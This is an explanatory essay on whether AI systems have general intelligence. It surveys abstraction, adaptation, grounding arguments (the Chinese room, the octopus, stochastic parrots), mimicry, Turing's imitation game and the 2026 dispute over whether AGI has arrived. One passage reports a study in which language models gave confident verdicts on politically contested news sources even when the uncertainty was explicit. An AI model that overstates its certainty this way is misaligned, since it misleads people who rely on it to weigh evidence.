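# Abstract Reasoning, Adaptation and General Intelligence in Humans and AI Systems

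## The argument and the terms it uses

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A person shows it by filling in a tax form, settling a quarrel between two children and working out why a borrowed bicycle will not change gear, all in one day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that breadth of competence, and researchers disagree about whether such machines already exist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such machines do not exist, and that people who claim otherwise mistake high test scores for intelligence.

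The dispute is mainly about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, and they learn to predict the next piece of a text.

### The premises and the usual reply

The case against machine general intelligence, in its plainest form, runs as follows:

1. Human general intelligence depends on abstract reasoning and on adaptation.
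2. Current AI systems lack both.
3. So current AI systems are not generally intelligent.

The claim about people starts from ordinary observation. In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on abstraction and analogy, highlights people's ability to apply a concept to a new situation through analogy and metaphor. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* traces this ability to infancy, when learning through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention grounds later abstract reasoning. Language models learn from text, without that kind of experience.

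To support the claim about machines, critics point to failures that seem inconsistent with the machines' successes. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that outperform people on advanced mathematics but make mistakes on elementary-school problems, or that answer a question in one wording but struggle with it in another. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They judge current models too brittle, and too dependent on people to set up and check their tasks, to meet it. Their judgement concerns the systems of early 2026, and a later release could make it false while the claim about people remained true.

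Someone could also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The first premise concerns what *human* general intelligence depends on, so the argument needs a further assumption that any general intelligence must depend on the same things. Similar assumptions fail in other cases. People rely on a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus to wake at a regular hour, but an alarm clock keeps time without any such cells. The assumption is hard to reject if "adaptation" just means coping with the unfamiliar, since general intelligence includes that by definition, but much easier to reject if "adaptation" and "abstract reasoning" name particular processes in the human head.

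The usual reply to the argument is that we do not know how humans do it either. How much this reply weakens the argument depends on which part it challenges.

The reply to the claim about people is that observers infer abstract reasoning from human success on new problems, when some of that success might come from a large stock of remembered cases. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's 2013 term for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

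Critics who claim that machines do not reason abstractly need to say what test they are using. If the test is behaviour, a machine that passes has as strong a claim to abstract reasoning as a person who passes. If the test is an inner process, the critics have to say which one, and we do not yet know which process people use. But our ignorance about brains does not excuse a system that cannot solve a new puzzle that most people solve.

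The remaining objection is to the step from the premises to the conclusion. As long as it is unknown how humans achieve general competence, nobody can say that theirs is the only way. Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, reports that Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue this and treat many qualities of human cognition as not essential to general intelligence.

Even where the reply succeeds, it is an appeal to ignorance, so it gives no positive evidence that any machine reasons abstractly. Some critics also deny that we are equally ignorant about minds and machines. One of them, Vannacci (2026), argues in *AI and the human mind* that only the mind is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose inner workings are hidden.

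### Abstraction, adaptation, and two kinds of intelligence

Abstraction means finding the feature or relation that different cases share and using it in new cases. A child who has learned to queue at a bakery will soon see that paper tickets at a pharmacy and a recorded voice announcing "you are third in line" also mean there is a queue. These queues look and sound nothing alike, but in all of them whoever came first goes first.

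Adaptation means learning from experience in an unfamiliar situation how to act well in it. For example, a driver who rents a car abroad may at first turn on the wipers when she means to signal, but by evening she has stopped making the mistake. François Chollet, an AI researcher, bases his definition of intelligence on how efficiently a system learns new skills in this way.

Generalisation means success on cases that differ from those a system learned from, and whether it amounts to abstraction is part of the dispute. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that a 1964 experiment with pigeons shows abstraction. The pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Yet they found something that different pictures share and used it on new ones. Anyone who denies that this is abstraction must require something more, presumably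 transfer to tasks unlike the one the pigeons practised.

Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the ability to use knowledge and skills already acquired. A cook making a sauce for the hundredth time draws on crystallised intelligence. If the power fails and she has to finish dinner on a camping stove, she needs fluid intelligence too.

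The distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence matters more for machines than for people, because a language model may have seen the test questions during training. A score that looks like fluid intelligence may then partly reflect crystallised intelligence, or just recall. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) gives an early example from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Critics noticed that on one coding test it did substantially better on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones.

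### How a language model is built and trained

Modern language models share a design called the Transformer, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains step by step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean. A series of processing blocks then uses an operation called attention to revise every vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. Finally, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

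How well it does this depends on its weights, the network's adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. During the main phase of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each successive token in an enormous quantity of text. The training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this throughout the text. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about France. Keller and Eisenmann call it surprising that such a simple objective produces models that can handle a vast range of tasks, since earlier networks typically learned one task each from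 examples that people had labelled.

Training continues after that. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train models to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps before answering. In a common version, a program checks the final answer to a mathematical or coding problem, and training reinforces the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that tuning on instructions and feedback changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is a mistake to picture tuning as a filter added to a neutral core. For the same reason, "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of a finished model, which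 still produces one token at a time but has been trained to make its output helpful or correct as well as likely.

A language model's weights do not change after training ends, so it does not learn from conversations in the way it learned from its training text. It keeps new information in its context, which is the text it is currently processing, or in notes that the surrounding software stores and feeds back. In a test, this software is called the harness, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. A critic who says that language models cannot adapt therefore has to specify whether the claim covers only the frozen weights or the whole system, including its notes and tools.

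### Performance and competence

Test results are evidence about an ability, but they can overstate or understate it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies to AI the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in language. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has performed badly but still knows the past tense of "swim".

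Mitchell describes an AI system whose performance overstated its competence. It successfully picked out malignant tumours in photographs of skin, but an important cue was the presence of a ruler, which photographs of harmless tumours tended not to include. A shortcut is a pattern like this one, which gives the right answers on a test without the concept the test was designed to measure. No score on that set of photographs could have revealed it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* raises the same concern about language models, whose results on standard tests, or benchmarks, rarely predict what they can do in the real world.

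Firestone illustrates the opposite error with babies. They drop their favourite toys with no sign of concern, which could mean that they don't know unsupported things fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. To test infants without relying on their hands, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects. Firestone interprets this as surprise, and so as evidence that infants know unsupported things fall, even though their toy-dropping had hidden it.

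Machines can be handicapped in much the same way. Some image-recognition networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". This error is less strange than it looks, because the networks must pick a label from a fixed list and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a similarly restricted list, their choices matched the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

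Removing a handicap can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax. Firestone holds machines to the standard that psychologists apply to infants and chimpanzees, which is that a failure is good evidence of missing competence only after the tester has dealt with the obstacles that might explain it.

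### Marr's levels, on a pocket calculator

"We do not know how humans do it" can mean several things, and a 1982 scheme from the vision scientist David Marr helps make it precise. Marr proposed that a full account of any information-processing system must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out that procedure.

The problem a pocket calculator solves is arithmetic. An account at this level specifies what addition is (the order of the numbers makes no difference, and adding zero changes nothing) and why a shopper would want sums rather than products. The procedure is typically the one children learn at school: represent each number as a row of digits, add column by column from the right, and carry. The physical parts are transistors, a battery and keys. Each level only partly determines the others. A child with a pencil can follow the calculator's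 procedure without transistors, and a calculator could in principle solve the same problem by looking up each answer in a stored table, though for pairs of eight-digit numbers that table would need around ten thousand trillion entries.

Keller and Eisenmann apply the scheme to language models. They find that engineers understand the chips, wrote the software, which comes down to a long series of matrix multiplications, and chose the training objective, but cannot predict from this what a model will be able to do. The engineers lack a description of the procedure that the trained weights embody, the counterpart of "add the columns and carry". The reply that humans are a mystery too is mainly about this middle level. People can say what problem they are solving when they do a sum or plan a journey, and biologists know a good deal about neurons, but neither group can write down the steps in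 between.

### Ability-based and model-based understanding

Two people can agree on all of a machine's test results and on how it works inside, yet still disagree about whether it understands anything. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two invented programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and gets 83 per cent of the test questions right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. It gets only 76 per cent right because the formula ignores air resistance.

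On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, would be such a standard if it were extended from intelligence to understanding. LOOK-UP has the better raw scores, but someone who holds an ability-based account can also test how well each program generalises. For 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns about 31 metres and LOOK-UP returns no answer.

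On a model-based account, understanding consists in a system's internal contents, such as a representation of how the parts of its subject depend on one another. This account favours EQUATION over LOOK-UP without a further test, because only EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance. An account of this kind can also count against the sceptics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects in a stable way to the thing it models and supports reliable prediction. It argues that current neural networks often meet this requirement, though they generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

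Both accounts are hard to apply in some cases. Someone who judges understanding by ability has only finite test results, so they must decide how far the ability extends beyond them. For example, they must decide whether EQUATION understands falling objects or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Someone who judges by internal models must say which internal properties count and find a reliable way to detect them. Also, few people would say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encodes it but they commonly misapply it. This suggests that an internal model contributes little to understanding unless it guides behavior.

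Under an ability-based account, well-designed tests can settle whether AI systems lack abstract reasoning. A model-based account requires examining how the systems work internally, and claiming that people have what the systems lack requires examining people in the same way.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues note that either account can add conditions, such as a suitable history of contact with the thing understood or subjective experience of it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, but whether a system is intelligent is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

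## The view that AI systems only imitate human meaning

Many critics of language models hold that understanding a word requires some contact with what it stands for. A model trained on text has processed many sentences about apples but has never seen or eaten one, so on this view it reproduces the way people talk about apples without meaning anything by it. Some arguments for this view imply that a model's mistakes will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, while others would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

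### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an enormous rulebook. Chinese speakers outside pass in written questions. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and passes them back, and the Chinese speakers take them for a native speaker's answers. Searle held that there is no understanding of Chinese anywhere in the room. A computer running a program also only follows rules about shapes, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

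The best-known answer is the systems reply, which grants that the person understands no Chinese but holds that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes does. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still have no idea what the characters meant. Defenders of the systems reply counter that if someone asks the man in Chinese whether he is hungry, the rules may produce a "yes" that doesn't depend on whether he is, which suggests that the answers belong to something other than the man.

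Testing the room's answers can't settle the dispute, because Searle stipulated that they are perfect. Anyone who judges understanding by ability must accept that the room understands. Someone who judges it by internal models would first want to check whether the rulebook is a list of stock replies or contains rules for keeping track of who did what to whom in a story.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned Searle's puzzle into one about learning. His symbol grounding problem, as *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) recounts, is that no one could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad's version allows more possibility of machine understanding than Searle's does, because a machine with cameras and arms could connect some of its words directly to things.

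The dictionary example also understates how much information text contains. A dictionary gives one short definition per word, but a large body of text shows each word used in thousands of sentences. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites a 2017 result by Lample and colleagues, who took word representations learned separately from text in different languages and aligned them well enough to translate, without knowing in advance which words matched. In principle, then, an English speaker could work out what Chinese text means in English without a bilingual dictionary or a teacher. This shows that patterns among words carry a surprising amount of information about what the words mean, but it does not solve Harnad's problem, since the English speaker already has a language connected to the world.

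### The octopus

Bender and Koller, two computational linguists, apply the grounding problem to language models. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. A guest who remarks that it is chilly may want the host to shut a window, and a host who gets up to shut it has understood. Their argument then has three premises:

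1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

In a story that illustrates the argument, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O manages small talk, which mostly has a social function and only needs to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it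 sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and O cannot give any useful advice.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller make a prediction about behaviour, which is that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A present-day assistant gives sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written a great deal about them. O had only the small talk of two islanders to learn from. It may therefore have failed as much because its data were narrow as because they were text.

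Bender and Koller also offer a cleaner example, a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub. The meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. They stipulate that the model never sees a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, so it has no evidence of what the programs do. Under that condition, it is plausible that the model could not learn what the programs mean. Real collections of code do not meet the condition, because programmers write comments about what their code does and tests that pair an input with the expected result. Ordinary text contains similar evidence, since people often describe a situation, report what somebody said in it and then tell what happened.

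### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus test is based on the assumption that reference, the link between a word and an object, determines meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there are none, and "perpetual motion machine" although there could not be any. Even an everyday term like "postage stamp" does not get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. We can imagine glass stamps, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or scents that intelligent ants use as stamps. In each case, roughly, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. On this account, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery, so a model that has learned those relations has part of the meaning.

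The examples are a good argument against the idea that a word means the object it refers to, but Bender and Koller do not quite hold that idea. Their communicative intents can be about bank accounts, computer file systems or a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, so they can also be about an aphid-sized accordion. The deeper disagreement is over whether text contains enough information for a learner to work out what people had in mind when they wrote it.

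Piantadosi and Hill think text can carry a good deal of information about human concepts. They compare the learner to an astronomer who works out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. Human concepts produced the text in a similar way. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a mathematical result by Packard and colleagues (1980), who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them over time. This shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can extract from such a record, but it does not prove that text is one.

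Piantadosi and Hill report more direct evidence on colour. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained only on text recovers key features of the geometry of colour space, and Patel and Pavlick found that language models need only a few examples connected to the real world to line up the rest of their structure with it. If this holds generally, O needs far less contact with the island than Bender and Koller suppose. O might know from the messages that coconuts are round, hard and hairy, and it could find the coconut once it could recognise those few properties by touch.

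But it would still need those few. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises this objection to role-based theories generally, arguing that they too need some interaction with the world because something has to connect "cat" with seeing cats and with what people do about them. Piantadosi and Hill hold a similar view. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others, and expect that experience of acting in an environment like ours may give machines their richest understanding.

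### Borrowed reference

Another reply grants that words need a link to things but holds that a model's words already have one, supplied by the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace it, they would not be stating anything. If Luke, a logic student, sent it as a text message, he would be making a false statement about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was mistaken, and could not tell him from Gödel, so Luke's knowledge cannot be what makes the name refer to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

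Externalism, an idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, locates the source of reference outside the speaker's head. In Putnam's example, many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. When they call an elm a beech, they say something false, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. They rely on other speakers who know the difference.

If Luke can refer with so little to go on, a model trained on the same sentence might too. The words in its training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has any access to those things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and that having no experience of Peano does not exclude it, though they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. For illustration, they imagine Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber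 and learns language through a screen. Most people would say that Izzy's "Get me out of here!" is about the chamber.

The difficult question is whether a model can have the required intentions. Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, a condition discussed in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but holds that speakers' intentions still help to fix reference, and notes that a person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but suggest it would have to be undemanding, since small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

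Showing that a model's words refer to things in the world would not show how much the model understands. Bender and Koller argued that a model cannot *learn* the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they are asking a different question, whether the words *have* such a relation. Luke's message refers to Peano even though Luke understands next to nothing about Peano. If a model's words refer in the same way, its output is more than a pattern in the sand, but the model may still understand very little.

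### Training on images and feedback

Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems trained only to predict strings of text, and few of the systems people now argue about fit that description. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" to include systems that also process images and commands to other software. Developers also train models on people's ratings and on checked answers to problems, which involves more than predicting text.

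Training on images gives AI models some of the connection between words and things that text alone lacks. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on both images and text match human judgements about meaning better than models trained only on text, but still lack much of what a full account of meaning would require, including the ability to simulate how their own behaviour changes their surroundings.

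Feedback bears on the octopus argument more directly. Bender and Koller thought O's task was hopeless because O could not form and test guesses about what A and B intended. A model in training gets something like such a test when a person marks its reply as unhelpful, often because the reply missed what the person wanted. This signal is crude, and its existence alone doesn't establish how much a model has learned from it. But the octopus argument was meant to show that learning meaning is impossible in principle, and it no longer shows this for a model trained with images and feedback.

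### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability, comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an article largely about the social harms of large models. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, guided by probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". They go further than the slogan suggests, denying that a model means to communicate anything or that its text draws on any picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking.

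Proponents of this view also explain why readers would be fooled. People interpret speech by guessing at what the speaker believes and wants, and they do the same with a model's output, so they supply the coherence themselves. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, already credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They add that not every such attribution has to be mistaken, just as people see real faces as well as imagined ones.

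Taken literally, the parrot description has consequences that researchers can check. If a model succeeds only by exploiting surface patterns, its scores should fall sharply when testers remove those patterns but keep the problem the same. It should also do badly on questions unlike anything it has read, and researchers who look inside the network should find no representation of the situations the text describes.

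In 2021 the evidence on altered tests supported the critics. Bender and Koller describe two studies of BERT, an influential language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT did unreasonably well on a test of understanding arguments. They then added examples that negated one part of each original, so that particular words no longer helped predict the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT could judge if one sentence follows from another. It relied heavily on shared words, which are a bad guide for pairs like "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer". It scored significantly below chance on examples designed to make this approach fail.

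These are good demonstrations of shortcuts in BERT, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that no actual language understanding takes place when language models do such tasks. That conclusion depends on their theoretical argument that a language model's text cannot rest on a model of the world or of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Piantadosi and Hill reject this kind of inference from training to result. They give the counterexample of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and shares the language models' Transformer design. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often leaves a gap for one in exactly the right place and arranges the surrounding parts of the protein correctly. To predict shapes well, it evidently had to learn some chemistry that nobody had put in the data. Determining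 whether predicting text has had a similar effect requires examining the finished network as well as how it was trained.

On intent, Piantadosi and Hill distinguish having something to express from having a goal in expressing it. They credit models with the first, to the extent that a model's words come from internal states with conceptual roles. Their view, an educated guess in 2022, was that models probably also do some implicit planning, though less sophisticated than a person's.

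### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) state the suspicion that AI systems only imitate more carefully in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Their argument is about consciousness, and whether it also works for intelligence is a separate question.

The argument begins with mimicry in nature. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators have learned to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because of its effect on predators, whether or not viceroys are toxic themselves. Mimicry in this sense involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The receiver treats a visible sign in the model as an indication of a hidden trait, and the mimic has the sign because of how the receiver reacts to it. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is another case. The word normally indicates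 that a person intends to greet someone, but from the toy it indicates only that the manufacturer knows what children like.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that when something is a mimic, the sign alone is not normally enough to infer the trait. They count many AI systems as mimics of the outward signs of consciousness, because pretraining rewards only similarity to human text. They conclude that nobody can infer consciousness in those systems from the signs that would indicate it in a person. A mimic may still have the trait, just as some viceroy butterflies may be toxic to some predators, but showing that it does takes further evidence.

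The reasoning can be put in terms of probability. A sign is strong evidence of a trait when

*P*(sign | trait) / *P*(sign | no trait)

is large, meaning that the sign is much likelier with the trait than without it. Mimicry raises the lower number. A toy with no intention to greet says "hello" every time, so the ratio is about one and the greeting is no evidence at all.

Some signs of intelligence are easier than others to imitate without the underlying ability. A model can write "let me think about this carefully", adopt a thoughtful tone or sound confident without having reasoned well, since human text is full of such phrases. A correct solution to a new and difficult problem is harder to fake. If someone asks for the product of two random eight-digit numbers, a system has almost no chance of producing the right digits without some procedure for multiplying, whether or not it was built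 to please an audience. Imitating this sign requires the ability, at least in the narrow sense of getting such answers right. A shortcut can still produce correct answers on a badly designed test, but that problem arises with any test-taker.

Schwitzgebel and Pober concede much of this. They note that the obvious way to act reliably as if one has a long-term memory is to have one, and that a demanding enough receiver could force a mimic to acquire the real trait. They also see an advantage in their argument being available to sceptics about AI consciousness who accept that AI may match or surpass people in what it can do.

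Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if a chatbot names Sacramento as the capital of California, we cannot infer that it knows this, because its answer follows human text and would have been different if the text had named another city, even if Sacramento were still the capital. But most people outside California also learned the fact from a book or a teacher and would have repeated a mistake. The way children learn words provides a better contrast. A child who says "blicket" on seeing a blicket is responding to the object, whereas a model trained only on text has no objects to respond to. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training weakens this contrast, because it can reward answers for being correct or for achieving a goal, and that systems trained this way are no longer pure mimics.

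### Like outputs from unlike processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply to the claim by Chen, Belkin and colleagues that general intelligence has arrived. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Their animal example is the pigeons that sorted photographs. For language models, they cite a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, on how people and models judge the reliability of news sources.

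In that study, people and language models rated sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same final classifications as the people but used systematically different criteria. The contrast was clearest for politically controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence. People often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, citing uncertainty, lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. Models tended to give a confident classification, even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "epistemia", the substitution of plausible-sounding text for the work of evaluating evidence. Their essay gives no figures for these differences, so it does not show how large they were or whether some models did better than others.

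The finding matters, particularly to anyone who relies on a model to vet sources, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. They write that behavioural similarity alone provides "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgement or reliable generalisation. Yet Loru and colleagues found the difference by looking at behaviour. When they examined confidence and stated reasons as well as final verdicts, the resemblance did not hold. This is a reason to use more searching tests. The finding also leaves open whether a different process is a worse one. Unwarranted confidence is a defect in a judge of news, but a model could weigh evidence very differently from a person and still weigh it well.

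Quattrociocchi and colleagues list several shortcomings of AI systems besides their dependence on people, including a lack of persistent goals, trouble reasoning over long tasks and results that change with the wording of a request. They also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and studies suggesting that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation.

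Some of these points are more dated than others. The studies of jobs date from 2023 and describe the models of that time. Productivity also depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work, so a small effect is weak evidence about what the models can do. AI systems now depend on people in fewer cases than the list implies. Van Duijn and colleagues describe harnesses that take a model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing the result until it completes a task, with no person steering it. People still choose the task and write the harness, and if the harness stores the goal, it is debatable whether the model itself has a persistent goal or only the system around it does. Models' difficulty with long tasks is a matter of degree. Their sensitivity to wording is the more fundamental objection, because someone who has understood a problem should recognise it when it is phrased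 differently. Testers can check this again with each new model.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss reports that AI models had solved some of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, they attribute these proofs mainly to fast search and recombination of known techniques, and they note that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. This is a fair explanation of a handful of isolated proofs, but it would not explain a model that regularly solved problems on which specialists had worked hard and failed.

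## The view that behaviour which generalises is enough

Some people call machines intelligent without making any claim about what goes on inside them. They think it is enough for a system to cope well with a wide enough range of problems, including new ones. This can mean that such behaviour is what intelligence is, or only that it is good evidence of intelligence. The claim about evidence is much easier to defend, though its supporters sometimes argue as if such behaviour were intelligence by definition.

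### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those had to follow common usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he considers absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

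Players type their answers so that looks and voices don't affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover almost anything, and his examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, the respondent takes about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but it fits the game, because quick and faultless arithmetic would identify a machine.

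Turing saw that the imitation game is unfair to a machine that thinks in a very unhuman way. He called this objection a very strong one, but answered that we can set it aside if a machine plays well anyway. On this reading, passing is strong evidence that a machine thinks, while failing is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Turing also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, which is a fair description of language models.

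Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Machines took longer than that to reach this level, but then exceeded it. Johnson reports that in a study at UC San Diego in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human.

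That result may reflect the judges as much as the machine. Block made this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using the chatbot ELIZA as his example. The program was about two hundred lines long and worked mainly by searching for keywords, with "father" ranked above "everybody". If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Whether something thinks can hardly depend on how gullible or suspicious its judges are.

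Turing did not define thinking. He considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. He was too optimistic, since critics disputed the claim within days when Chen, Belkin and two colleagues declared in *Nature* in February 2026 that general intelligence had arrived.

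### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They divide it into breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. In their view, an ordinary person clearly has enough of both and a pocket calculator clearly does not, despite its superhuman arithmetic. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

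Taking individual people as the standard lets them drop four requirements. The first is perfection, since even specialists have gaps and make mistakes in their own field. The second is universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task, and humans are still considered intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can. The third is that the system works the way humans do. The fourth is superintelligence, meaning ability beyond that of any person, since no human would meet that requirement.

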